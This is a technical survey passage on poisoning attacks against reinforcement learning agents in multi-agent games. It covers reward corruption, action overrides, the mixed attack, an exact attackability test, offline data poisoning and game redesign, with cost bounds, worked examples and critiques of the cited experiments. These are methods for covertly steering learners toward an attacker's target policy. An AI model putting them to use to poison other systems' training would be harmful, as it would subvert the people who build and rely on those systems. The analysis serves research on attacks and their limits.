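Rangi and colleagues built an attack of this form against a single learner. The attacker doesn't know the game, only how noisy the rewards are and that their means lie between $-M$ and $M$. It keeps upper and lower confidence bounds on the mean reward of every action in every state. When the learner departs from the target action, the attacker replaces the reward with the target action's lower bound minus a small margin and, for each remaining step, minus the difference between the highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound anywhere in the game.

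This attacker never estimates the transitions between states. It assumes the best possible future for a learner that departs from the target policy and the worst for one that follows it, so the penalty is large enough whatever the transitions are. Not learning the transitions makes each penalty larger by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{\log T}$. Against a learner whose regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the total reward change is also of order $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

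Such penalties can push rewards far outside their usual range, where a simple check would catch them.

### An exact test for a single learner

Liu and Lai's conditions are sufficient, so a game that fails them may still be open to attack. For reward corruption against a single learner, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test meant to identify both when the attack works and when it doesn't.

The test applies to linear Markov decision processes. In this model, a list of $d$ numbers called features, $\phi(s,a)$, describes each state-action pair, and the mean reward is a weighted sum of these features, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case in which every pair has its own feature. When pairs share features, the learner uses what it finds out about one action to predict the rewards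 of others.

The test looks for altered weights $\theta^\dagger_h$ that give the target policy the largest possible margin $\epsilon$, subject to three constraints:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value exceeds that of any other action by at least $\epsilon$.
- The rewards for the target action in those states stay as they are.
- The vector $\theta^\dagger_h$ has length at most $\sqrt{d}$ at every step.

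This is a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions. Its solution, $\epsilon^*$, is the largest margin by which the attacker can make the target policy look best without interfering when the learner follows it. By the theorem, the process is attackable exactly when $\epsilon^*$ is positive.

A positive gap is enough for the same reason as in the attacks above. The attacker delivers the altered rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy or reaches a state that the policy would not visit. Each departure adds at least $\epsilon^*$ to the learner's regret, so the number of departures is at most the regret divided by $\epsilon^*$. The cost of each intervention is bounded, so the total cost is sublinear.

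An instance can resist the attack, as in this small example. A machine can run at half or full power, and the learner assumes that reward is proportional to power. Half power gives a reward of 0.5, full power gives 1, and the attacker wants the learner to choose half. The only feature is the power level, so the learner estimates a single number, the reward per unit of power. If the attacker leaves the reward for half power unchanged, this estimate is 1, and full power must then appear to give a reward of 1. The gap between half and full power is therefore 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

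The attacker could deliver 0 whenever the learner chose full power, which would lower the learner's estimate for a while. But if the learner then ran at half power almost all the time, nearly all its data would be genuine, so its estimate would return to 1 and it would try full power again. A learner that kept a separate estimate for each setting would lack this protection, because the zeros would affect only its estimate for full power.

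The proof that a negative gap blocks the attack generalises this argument. It uses LSVI-UCB, a standard learner with no defence against manipulation, which fits a linear model to its data and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose an attack with sublinear cost made this learner almost always follow the target policy. The corrupted rewards would then be a vanishing share of its data on that policy, so its estimates for the policy would approach the true values. Its fitted model would also rank the target action at least as high as the alternatives. One could then use this model to build a solution to the program with a gap of at least 0, which contradicts the negative gap.

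Under the theorem, a process is attackable only if attacks exist against every learner with sublinear regret, so a negative gap shows that attacks fail against at least one such learner. They might still succeed against another. When the gap is exactly 0, the attacker can achieve at most a tie within the program, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues classify the instance as robust. Their argument for this case covers only attacks of the form the program describes.

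The result also depends on the limits on the altered rewards. For the previous section's two-state example, in which the agent should always stay, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report a gap of −0.1. That figure requires the altered rewards to be at least 0. The program as written limits only the length of the whole vector, which would allow a reward of about −1.3 for switching in either state, and the gap would then be positive. The researchers note that a cap on the change to each reward can replace the length limit without affecting the proof.

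An attacker that has a target policy but doesn't know the process can use a two-stage attack. The attack first steers the learner towards the target while gathering data, then switches to fixed penalties. Under several technical conditions, the attack cost against one family of learners grows like $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ here is the number of episodes. If the procedure fails to find suitable penalties, the process may still be attackable by other means.

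### Does the test predict attacks in simulated control tasks?

Few realistic tasks are linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a deep-learning method, contrastive representation learning, to find features that make a task approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated control tasks: making a two-legged robot run (Half-Cheetah), driving a car up a hill (MountainCar) and balancing a pendulum upright (Pendulum). To obtain target policies, they trained agents on altered rewards for running the robot backwards, driving the car up the opposite hill and keeping the pendulum at a right angle.

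The training is partly random, so different runs on the same task produced different sets of features. The test classified some sets as vulnerable and others as robust. The researchers collected 100 vulnerable sets and 100 robust sets, and attacked a learner on each for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the total reward change grew sublinearly and whether the learner adopted the attacker's policy.

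| Task | Vulnerable: sublinear cost | Vulnerable: target learned | Robust: cost not sublinear | Robust: target not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test's predictions were right in most cases, but errors were more common among the cases it classified as robust. In 7% to 12% of those cases, the learner adopted the attacker's policy. These errors matter most to anyone relying on a negative gap for protection.

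Two of the measurements are rough. Whether a cost is sublinear depends on how it grows as the number of episodes increases without limit, and 20,000 episodes show only whether the curve has begun to flatten. To plot how the learner's policy approached the target, the researchers compared the weights of the two neural networks, but networks with different weights can behave alike.

The experiments also tested robustness for particular learned features. The same task could be vulnerable with one set of features and robust with another, so a test result for one set does not establish whether the task itself is safe. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say in their theoretical discussion that the guarantee may not hold in the original environment, but they claim in their conclusion that the test accurately predicts attacks there.

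### Several learners

Neither Liu and Lai nor Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact test for when one power is enough against several agents. As the previous section noted, an attacker who changes the payoffs in a one-step game can install any target at sublinear cost, so reward corruption needs no test there. For longer games, Liu and Lai's conditions identify some cases where one power is enough, and their counterexamples identify some where no fixed rule works. Many games are covered by neither.

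The single-learner program does not extend directly to several agents. It compares the target action with the alternatives, assuming that the learner follows the target policy afterwards. With several agents, the comparison also depends on what the others do, and they may coordinate. Requiring the target action to be dominant for every agent would remove this dependence but would be too strict, because an attack can succeed without dominance if it rules out every unwanted coarse correlated equilibrium. Proving that a game resists attack would also require a specific set of learning algorithms that, with all the agents learning at once, withstand every attack that uses little manipulation. For a single learner, LSVI-UCB is such an algorithm.

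## How do the two powers work together, and what does the attack cost?

An attacker who can both override actions and corrupt rewards can teach agents almost any target policy without knowing the game. Rangi and colleagues introduced this mixed attack in 2022 for a single learner, and Liu and Lai extended it to several agents a year later. At each step, the attacker compares every agent's chosen action with that agent's target action:

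- If the two match, the attacker changes neither the action nor the reward.
- If they differ, the attacker makes the environment execute the target action, then replaces the agent's reward with 0.

This attacker is gray-box because it needs to know only the target policy. It estimates nothing and makes only one comparison per agent at each step. It treats the agents separately, so an agent that follows the target policy receives its true reward even when others deviate.

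### Why the combination succeeds

Whatever the agents choose, the environment receives the target joint action. The post-attack game is therefore very simple:

$$\tilde{P}_h(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = P_h(s' \mid s, \pi^\dagger_h(s)), \qquad \tilde{R}_{i,h}(s, \mathbf{a}) = R_{i,h}(s, \pi^\dagger_h(s))\,\mathbb{1}\left(a_i = \pi^\dagger_{i,h}(s)\right).$$

The next state does not depend on anyone's choice, and each agent's reward depends only on the state and its own choice. If the attacker wants both agents to defect in the cooperate/defect game, the mean rewards become:

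| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0.1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 |

Under the combined attack, each agent gets a reward of 0.1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Overrides alone failed because no joint action in the original game gives less than 0.1, so the attacker has to corrupt rewards to punish cooperation with 0.

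Reward corruption alone failed in the three-state game because an agent that cooperated in $s_1$ usually moved on to a better state. Under the mixed attack, the agents always move on as if both had defected, so the second step is worth 0.18 on average whether an agent cooperates or defects in $s_1$. Defecting there yields 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38 over the episode, compared with 0.18 for cooperating.

Rangi and colleagues designed the attack so that the target action earns the most reward both at the current step and over the rest of the episode. A learner that looks only one step ahead therefore reaches the same policy as one that plans further ahead.

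The override and the zero reward also matter at different times. The override puts the target policy into effect from the first step, before the agents have learned anything, which is enough for an attacker who cares only about what the environment executes. If the attacker did nothing else in the cooperate/defect game, both actions would earn a reward of 0.1, and if the agents chose between them at random, the attacker would need about a million overrides in a million rounds. The zero rewards teach the agents to choose the target action themselves, after which the attacker rarely has to act.

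Joint defection is now the only coarse correlated equilibrium. Liu and Lai write that no other policy is even an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium if $\epsilon$ is below $R_{\min}$, the lowest mean reward that any agent gets for following the target policy in any state and step. This claim is slightly too strong. In this game $R_{\min}$ is 0.1, but if a mediator tosses a coin to pick one agent to defect while the other cooperates, each agent averages 0.05 and could gain only 0.05 by always defecting, so the policy is a 0.05-approximate equilibrium. The bounds on loss and cost do not depend on this claim.

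### From regret to cost

Since an agent's choices do not affect the next state, departing from the target costs it exactly the reward it would have received at that step. Over an episode, the agent's shortfall compared with always complying is

$$\tilde{V}_{i,1}^{\pi^\dagger_i \times \pi_{-i}}(s_1) - \tilde{V}_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\left(a_{i,h} \ne \pi^\dagger_{i,h}(s_h)\right) R_{i,h}(s_h, \pi^\dagger_h(s_h))\right].$$

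Always complying is one of the fixed policies that regret uses as a benchmark, so an agent's regret is at least the sum of these shortfalls. Each departure adds at least $R_{\min}$. If the regret is at most $\mathcal{R}(T)$, the agent departs at most $\mathcal{R}(T)/R_{\min}$ times on average. Each departure leads to one override and a reward change of at most 1, so for $m$ agents

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Loss1}] \le \frac{m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cost}] \le \frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}.$$

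With two agents, a regret of 1,000 each and $R_{\min} = 0.1$, the agents depart at most 20,000 times and the attack costs at most 40,000. The cost bound contains only a single factor of $m$, the number of agents, because the attacker interferes only with the agents that depart. The corresponding bounds contain $m^3$ for the override attack in the previous section and $m^2$ for the reward attack.

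The cost bound is looser than necessary. The attacker overrides the action first, so it deletes the reward for the target action, which averages only 0.1 here. These deleted rewards are the shortfalls in the formula above, so their expected total is at most the agents' combined regret of 2,000. Adding the 20,000 overrides limits the cost to 22,000. In general, the bound falls to $m\,\mathcal{R}(T)(1 + 1/R_{\min})$.

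If each agent's regret equals the square root of the number of rounds, Liu and Lai's bounds grow as follows in the cooperate/defect game:

| Rounds | Regret per agent | Most departures | Share of all choices | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1% | 40,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.1% | 400,000 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 2 million | 0.01% | 4 million |

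Rangi and colleagues prove the single-agent version for learners whose regret over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{T}H^{\alpha}$, up to logarithmic factors, for some constant $\alpha \ge 1$. The number of overrides and the total reward change are then each of order $\sqrt{T}H^{\alpha}/R_{\min}$, up to logarithmic factors. Rangi and colleagues also argue that no attack can achieve slower growth against every such learner.

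### Target policies that pay nothing

The bounds have $R_{\min}$ in the denominator, so they weaken as the target policy's reward shrinks. If joint defection gave a reward of 0.01 instead of 0.1, agents with the same regret could depart from the target policy ten times as often. If it gave 0, agents would get the same reward whether they followed the target policy or departed from it.

Rangi and colleagues assume that every action has a positive mean reward, and describe this as a way to avoid a minor technicality about ties, but the assumption matters more than that for some tasks. For example, a robot might receive a reward of 1 when it plugs itself into a charger at the last of ten steps, and 0 before then. The mixed attack moves the robot along the target route whatever it chooses, and the robot receives 0 in the first nine steps whether or not it chooses the target action. It has a reason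 to choose the target action itself only at the tenth step, so the attacker may have to keep overriding its choices at the other nine steps indefinitely.

An attacker who knew the game could replace departures with actions that lead away from the charger, so that the robot would lose its final reward by departing. The gray-box attacker does not know enough to do this. It could instead add a small reward for compliance, but adding a fixed amount at every compliant step would make the attack cost grow linearly.

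This condition matters most to an attacker who wants to harm the agents, because the most harmful target policies give them the least reward. The mixed attack can slowly teach an agent to follow a policy with very low reward, but not one with zero reward.

Tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles, pose a similar problem. An agent will almost never choose exactly the target angle, so almost all its rewards would be zero and it would not learn which way to adjust. Liu and Lai suggest, but did not test, multiplying the reward by $e^{c\|a - a^\dagger\|}$, where $\|a - a^\dagger\|$ is the distance between the chosen and target actions. They do not specify the sign of $c$, but it has to be negative for the reward to shrink with distance. With $c = -1$, the agent would receive 61% of the reward for an action at distance 0.5 and 14% for one at distance 2.

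### Which learners the attack works on

Liu and Lai assume that every agent has sublinear regret in any Markov game without an attacker. Earlier sections described computational reasons to doubt that such agents exist, and there are statistical reasons too. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where a learner cannot see its opponent's actions and the opponent may change its policy in every episode. Its new algorithm has a regret guarantee of order $\sqrt{K}$, but only against a weaker benchmark than the best fixed policy in hindsight.

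They chose a weaker benchmark because of a result in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020). Against the best fixed policy, some games force a regret of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^H K},\, K\right\}.$$

The proof uses a problem in which one good sequence of actions is hidden among $2^H$ possibilities. Up to constant factors, regret can therefore grow linearly for the first $2^H$ episodes, which is about a million episodes if each has 20 steps. The hardness result by Liu, Wang and Jin shows that the problem remains even when the learner sees the opponent's actions and the opponent switches among only a few policies.

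These results do not protect agents from the mixed attack, because the attack replaces a problem that may be intractable with one that the agents can solve quickly. The proof of the bounds uses each agent's regret only in the post-attack game, where the other agents cannot affect its rewards or its next state. Each agent therefore faces a single-agent problem, which is especially easy because its own actions do not affect the next state either. In every state and step, one action has a fixed average reward and the others give no reward. The attack succeeds if each agent uses a single-agent algorithm with sublinear regret, even if that algorithm has no guarantee in games with other learners.

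Some common learners fail the assumption simply because they never stop exploring. Suppose an agent picks between its two actions at random in 1% of rounds, however long it has been training. It then departs from the target in at least 0.5% of rounds. Loss and cost both grow linearly with the number of rounds, so the attack is neither successful nor efficient under the definitions, even though the agent could still follow the target 99.5% of the time.

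### How V-learning responds

Liu and Lai ran all their multi-agent experiments on V-learning, the decentralised algorithm by Jin and colleagues. For every state and step, each agent keeps an estimate of the state's value, a count of its visits, and a probability for each of its own actions. At each step, it does the following:

1. It draws an action from its current probabilities, then receives a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
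2. It moves its value estimate for the state towards $r + V_{h+1}(s')$ plus a small bonus. The bonus keeps the estimates optimistic, which encourages exploration.
3. It computes a loss of $(H - r - V_{h+1}(s'))/H$ for the action and passes it to an adversarial bandit algorithm, which updates the action probabilities.

V-learning runs a separate adversarial bandit algorithm for every state and step. Each one is a learner for a single state, and its guarantee holds even if the losses change arbitrarily over time. That guarantee matters in a game because an action may become better or worse as the other agents learn. In the version that Liu and Lai attacked, an action's probability falls exponentially with its accumulated loss. The algorithm divides each observed loss by roughly the chosen action's probability, to compensate for trying some actions rarely.

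On the $t$-th visit to a state, the new observation gets a weight of $(H+1)/(H+t)$ in the value estimate. In a two-step game ($H=2$), the hundredth observation gets a weight of about 3%, compared with 1% in a plain average, so estimates from early training fade sooner.

The three-state game shows how the attack steers this algorithm. Suppose both agents currently defect at the second step and their value estimates are accurate. In $s_1$, the average loss is (2 − 0.2 − 0.18)/2 = 0.81 for defecting and (2 − 0 − 0.18)/2 = 0.91 for cooperating, so the bandit algorithm shifts towards defecting. If the attacker set the reward to 0 without overriding the action, an agent that cooperated would usually reach $s_3$. Its loss would be (2 − 0 − 0.82)/2 = 0.59, and it would learn to cooperate.

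Liu and Lai bound the departures of V-learning agents directly, without assuming sublinear regret in every game. Each agent departs at most

$$\frac{40}{R_{\min}}\sqrt{H^5 S A_{\max} K \iota}$$

times, where $S$ is the number of states, $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any agent has, and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor. This grows like $\sqrt{K}$, but the constant is large. If the attacker wants both agents to defect everywhere in the three-state game, the bound is about 26 million for a million episodes, when the guarantee may fail with probability 1%. Each agent makes only two million choices in that time. The bound rules nothing out until about 200 million episodes, so at realistic lengths the simulations are more informative.

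### The three attacks compared

Liu and Lai ran three attacks on the three-state game, and only the mixed attack succeeded when the target was to defect in every state. They report a length of ten million episodes, but their plots end at one million, during which the two agents make four million choices.

The vertical axes extend to 1.4 million for the cost and 1.8 million for the loss, so even under the least successful attack, the agents departed from the target in at most 45% of their choices.

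The two attacks that failed are not clearly defined in this test. In $s_2$, no joint action gives a lower reward than joint defection, so the override attack has no action to punish with. The formula for the reward attack gives a negative reward in $s_1$. Liu and Lai do not explain how they handled these cases. The comparison therefore adds little independent support to their impossibility theorems.

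All three attacks succeeded with the easier target, under which the agents defect only in $s_3$. The agents departed from this target in at most 0.3% of their choices.

The formulas suggest that the mixed attack has the lowest attack cost here too. Compliant agents reach $s_3$ in 90% of episodes. In that state, the mixed attack makes defecting better by 0.9, compared with 0.1 under either of the other attacks. If all of an agent's regret came from $s_3$ and totalled 1,000, the agent could choose not to defect there about 1,100 times under the mixed attack and 10,000 times under the reward attack.

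A single departure costs the mixed attacker more than the reward attacker. The mixed attacker's cost is 1.9, made up of 1 for the override and 0.9 for deleting the reward. When one agent departs, the reward attacker raises that agent's reward from 0.5 to 0.8 and the other's from 0.5 to 0.9, which costs 0.7. But there are far fewer departures under the mixed attack, so its total cost is lower, at about 2,100 compared with about 7,000 for the reward attack.

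### An attacker who has to find its target

Liu and Lai's black-box attacker, which starts with only a reward function, experiments first and runs the mixed attack afterwards. For the first $\tau$ episodes, the attacker overrides every action that differs from the one it wants to test, so the agents' choices have no effect on the environment. Each exploratory episode runs as follows:

1. For every state, step and joint action, the attacker calculates an upper and a lower bound on the total reward it could obtain from there on. It works backwards from the last step, using the average rewards and transition frequencies it has observed so far.
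2. In each state, it selects the joint action with the highest upper bound.
3. If the gap between the upper and lower bounds for the whole policy is the smallest so far, apart from a correction for uncertainty about the starting state, it saves the policy as its best candidate.
4. It makes the environment execute the selected actions and records its own rewards and the resulting states.
5. It gives every agent a reward of 1, whatever the agent chose.

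The margin between an estimate and its bounds is

$$B(N) = (H\sqrt{S} + 1)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2AH\tau/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the attacker has tried the joint action in that state and step, $A$ is the number of joint actions and $\delta$ is a small failure probability. Four times as many trials halve the margin. A joint action has a high upper bound if it has done well or if the attacker has rarely tried it, so the attacker either obtains a high reward or learns something.

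During the exploration phase, the constant reward of 1 prevents the agents from learning to prefer any action. V-learning starts with the highest possible value estimates, and a reward of 1 at every step keeps them there, so every action at step $h$ has the same loss, $(h-1)/H$. The agents' value estimates are still far too high when the phase ends.

The attacker then adopts the saved policy as its target and switches to the mixed attack. Liu and Lai mistakenly write that when an agent departs from the target policy in this phase, the attacker replaces its action with the one the agent already chose, which would change nothing. The attack would then only corrupt rewards, and V-learning agents in the three-state game would learn to cooperate in $s_1$. But Liu and Lai also write that this phase is the same as the mixed attack, and in their proof the next state depends on the target action,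 so they evidently meant that the attacker replaces the agent's action with the target action.

An abrupt switch can mislead learners that rely on old estimates. Liu, Luo and colleagues show this for a variant of V-learning that periodically restarts its bandit algorithms. In a simplified example, an opponent causes no loss for 990,000 rounds and the maximum loss of 1 for the last 10,000, but the running average ends at only 0.01.

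Outdated estimates hinder the attacker less because the next state does not depend on what an agent chooses. The inflated values therefore make all the agent's actions look better by the same amount, and only the rewards distinguish them. This is why Liu and Lai can prove their black-box result for V-learning. A learner whose guarantee covers only a fixed game would need a separate proof, since the post-attack game changes when exploration ends.

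### How long to explore

Exploring for longer gives the attacker a better target but delays the attack. During exploration, the attacker loses up to $H$ in its own reward per episode and may pay for an override and a reward change for every agent at every step, so its cost is at most $2mH\tau$. Afterwards, it loses a little in every episode because its target is not quite the best one. With probability at least $1 - 5\delta$, the average shortfall per episode is at most

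$$2H^2S\sqrt{\frac{2A\log(2SAH\tau/\delta)}{\tau}}.$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, exploration contributes $\tau$ to the loss, and the imperfect target contributes $K/\sqrt{\tau}$ over the whole run. For a million episodes, the two compare as follows:

| Exploratory episodes | Loss while exploring | Loss from an imperfect target | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
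| 160,000 | 160,000 | 2,500 | 162,500 |

The two losses are equal when $\tau = K^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 here. The agents' own learning adds a smaller term, of order $\sqrt{K}$. With this choice of $\tau$, both the loss and the cost are of order $K^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the attack is successful and efficient. The printed cost bound seems to omit a factor of $m$ in its attack-phase part, but this does not affect how the bound grows with $K$.

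An attacker does worse when it doesn't know the target. Ignoring constants again, $K^{2/3}$ is ten times $\sqrt{K}$ after a million episodes and a hundred times after a trillion. The attacker also needs to know roughly how long the agents will train, because if it chose $\tau$ once and training continued indefinitely, the loss from its imperfect target would grow linearly.

Some of this loss carries over into the policy that V-learning agents assemble after training, because that policy draws partly on the ones they used in the exploration phase. Liu and Lai show that this phase contributes at most $2\tau/K$ for each state and step, or 2% with 10,000 exploratory episodes in a million. The assembled policy falls short of the best policy for the attacker by an amount of order $K^{-1/3}$, which also goes to zero as $K$ grows.

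Exploration is the part of the attack that scales badly with the number of agents. Each V-learning agent needs to try only its own actions, but the attacker must compare joint actions, and the bound on its shortfall contains $\sqrt{A}$. With ten agents, the theorem could require an impractically long exploration phase unless the attacker already knew something about the game. Liu and Lai suggest using function approximation for large environments, which would let the attacker generalise from the joint actions it has tried to others.

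The attacker also cannot check in advance whether the policy it finds will give every agent a positive reward, though Liu and Lai assume that it will.

### Three robots

Liu and Lai tested the black-box attack on their three can-collecting robots. Each robot has two actions, so the attacker has eight joint actions to compare in each state. Each robot that searches gets a reward of 0.2 plus an equal share of 0.9. A robot with a low battery can go back to change it, for a reward of 0.2, or wait, for a reward of 0.3. The last three of the six steps represent night, when searching drains a high battery with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3.

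The experiments compared a gray-box attacker, who received the best target policy at the start, with a black-box attacker. Each was tested separately on two goals, helping robot 1 and harming robots 2 and 3. All the robots used V-learning for ten million episodes.

To help robot 1, the attacker tries to stop the other robots from searching at the same time. Without an attack, robot 2 could earn 0.65 by searching alongside robot 1. Under the mixed attack, if robot 2 chooses to search, the attacker makes it wait and it earns 0. It earns 0.4 if it chooses to wait, so it learns to do that.

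Cost and loss grew sublinearly for both attackers and both goals, and Liu and Lai report that the black-box attacker nearly matched the gray-box one. The robots made 180 million choices in all. The gray-box attacker's loss axis extends to 7 million, so if loss counts departures from the target, the robots departed from it in less than 4% of their choices. The cost axis extends to 9 million for both attackers.

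The two attackers' losses are harder to compare. The axis for the black-box attacker extends only to 1 million, but that attacker's loss is the reward it forgoes rather than the number of departures, so the smaller figure does not mean it did better. The costs are measured the same way for both attackers, so they are better evidence that the two performed similarly.

The black-box attacker did much better than the theory guarantees. Liu and Lai do not report how long it explored. If it explored for $K^{2/3}$ episodes, or about 46,000, the bound on its shortfall with $\delta = 0.01$ is about 50 per episode, although no policy can earn it as much as 7 per episode. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about 160 million exploratory episodes, sixteen times the length of the simulation.

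The simulation also departs from the model in the theorems, which requires rewards between 0 and 1. Liu and Lai added Gaussian noise, which can push individual rewards outside that range. The mean reward can also exceed 1, since a robot that searches alone earns an average of 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. An attacker who favours robot 1 tries to get it to search alone. The higher reward makes compliance more attractive to robot 1, so it probably helps the attack slightly.

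## What changes if the attacker edits recorded data, sets the payoffs or plays as one of the agents?

An attacker on the channel has to stay there for as long as the agents learn, but someone who supplies training data can edit it once and leave. Someone who sets the payoffs may do so openly and with good intentions. A player in the game controls only its own moves and what it reports about itself.

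### Editing the record before anyone learns from it

In offline learning, agents compute their policies from a fixed data set of past play, without trying out actions themselves. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who sees the whole data set and can change any reward in it before the agents receive it. The attacker leaves the recorded states and actions unchanged. The agents' learning methods may account for statistical error, but not for tampering.

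With recorded data, the attack cost is a single total instead of a quantity that grows with time. This removes the main obstacle to attacking through rewards alone, because a data set contains a limited number of compliant records. The attacker could set every reward for a target action to the maximum and every other reward to the minimum. An agent that follows the target would then receive the same future rewards from every state, so it could not gain by moving to a different state, as it could in the three-state game.

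That edit is usually far larger than necessary. To find the cheapest one, Wu and colleagues use a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. For a one-step game, let $R^\dagger_i(\mathbf{a})$ be the average of agent $i$'s edited rewards over all records of the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The attacker minimises the total size of its edits, subject to

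$$R^\dagger_i(\pi^\dagger_i, a_{-i}) \ge R^\dagger_i(a_i, a_{-i}) + \iota$$

for every agent $i$, every alternative action $a_i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. The edited rewards must also stay within the allowed range. The small margin $\iota$ makes each target action strictly dominant, so the attacker need assume only that agents avoid dominated actions.

Suppose the data set has 100 records of each joint action in the cooperate/defect game, and the attacker wants both agents to defect, with a margin of 0.01. When agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 0.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so the attacker has to shift the difference by 0.51 in each record. When agent 2 defects, the attacker has to shift the difference by 0.41. Over 100 records of each case, the reward changes add up to 92 for each agent, or 184 in total.

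More careful agents treat each average as an estimate with a margin of error. The attacker then needs the lowest plausible reward for the target to exceed the highest plausible reward for any alternative. If the margin is 0.05 either way, the attacker has to shift each difference by another 0.1, which raises the total to 224.

In longer games, the program works backwards from the last step and keeps upper and lower bounds on the Q-values. If it has a solution, the target policy is dominant in every game consistent with the edited data. A solution exists whenever

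$$\iota \le 2b - (H+1)\rho,$$

where rewards lie between $-b$ and $b$, and $\rho$ is the largest error in any estimated reward. Longer episodes therefore require more data, because the errors accumulate over the steps.

### Why a joint attack can be cheaper

An attacker could instead treat each agent as a separate single-agent learner. Wu and colleagues show that this can waste effort, using a game in which the attacker wants both agents to choose action 1:

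| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 already earns each agent 1 more than action 2, whatever the other does, so the joint attack doesn't need to change any rewards. But suppose the data set has 10 records of each pair of matching actions and 90 of each pair of differing actions. Averaged over the other agent's choices, action 1 earns 1.2 and action 2 earns 1.8. An attacker who looked only at these averages would change the recorded rewards by a total of at least 60 per agent to make action 1 look better.

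Whether the attacker can succeed without changing any rewards depends on what the agents see. Wu and colleagues assume that each agent sees everyone's actions in the data, but only its own rewards. An agent that saw only its own actions and took simple averages of its rewards would prefer action 2, so an attack that changed no rewards would fail against it.

The attacker can edit only recorded data, so if a joint action never appears in some state and step, the attacker cannot force some learners to adopt the target. With ten agents and two actions each, the data must cover 1,024 joint actions in every state and step. In the worst case, the amount of editing required also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

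### Faking a Nash equilibrium

When two agents have exactly opposed rewards, the attacker can aim to make the target the only Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker requirement than dominance. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. In a one-step game of this kind, a pair of actions played with certainty is the only equilibrium exactly when each agent would do worse by deviating alone. The same condition applies to the Q-values in each state and step of a longer game.

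This condition involves only the joint actions in which at least one agent follows the target. In rock-paper-scissors, with rock as the target for both players, these are five of the nine pairs. Suppose the data contain one record of each of the five, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. The attacker changes two results so that paper narrowly loses to rock. With a margin of 0.01, the rewards change by a total of 2.02. The dominant-strategy attack cannot work on this dataset because it needs records of the other four pairs.

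Where both attacks are possible, they also differ in how much they change the rewards. In the largest of three tests on randomly generated matching-pennies data, the Nash attack changed the rewards by a total of 99 on average, and the dominant-strategy attack by 198. Much of this difference may come from how the changes are counted. If the average rewards are close to their expected values, changing the result of one action pair makes the target dominant for both players. That change is twice as large if each player's reward is counted separately.

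A unique Nash equilibrium is enough when two agents have opposed rewards, unlike in the earlier game where agents could pass or name a number. With opposed rewards, a policy that is the only Nash equilibrium in every state at every step is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium.

Neither attack can reliably make agents adopt a randomised target. Even tiny changes in the rewards change the exact probabilities in a mixed equilibrium, so agents that allow for any error in their estimates will consider games with different equilibria.

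Both papers assume that the attacker can edit the whole data set. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns a single agent, describes a weaker attacker. In its scenario, developers train on openly shared data that anyone can contribute to, and a malicious contributor or processor changes only part of it. The linear program could model this by holding constant the records that the attacker cannot change, but it might then have no solution.

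### Setting the payoffs in the open

An attacker who corrupts rewards faces almost the same mathematical problem as a tax authority that wants to change people's behaviour. Ma and colleagues treat the two together as "game redesign". Before each round, a designer who knows the original game sets the payoff for every joint action. The players then choose their actions, and each sees only its own payoff. The designer is penalised for the difference between the original and altered payoffs of the joint action the players chose.

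One example is the volunteer's dilemma with three players. A volunteer gets 0, and a player who doesn't volunteer gets 1 if someone else does. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets −10. The designer wants all three to volunteer, and changes the payoffs as follows:

| Player's choice | No other volunteers | One other | Two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer, originally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't volunteer, originally | −10 | 1 | 1 |
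| Volunteer, redesigned | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Don't volunteer, redesigned | −10 | −1/3 | −2/3 |

Volunteering is now better by at least 2/3 in every case. Once everyone volunteers, the designer's cost is zero. In simulations, all three players volunteered in 60% of rounds when the game lasted 10,000 rounds, and in 98% when it lasted ten million. The average cost per round fell from 0.98 to 0.05.

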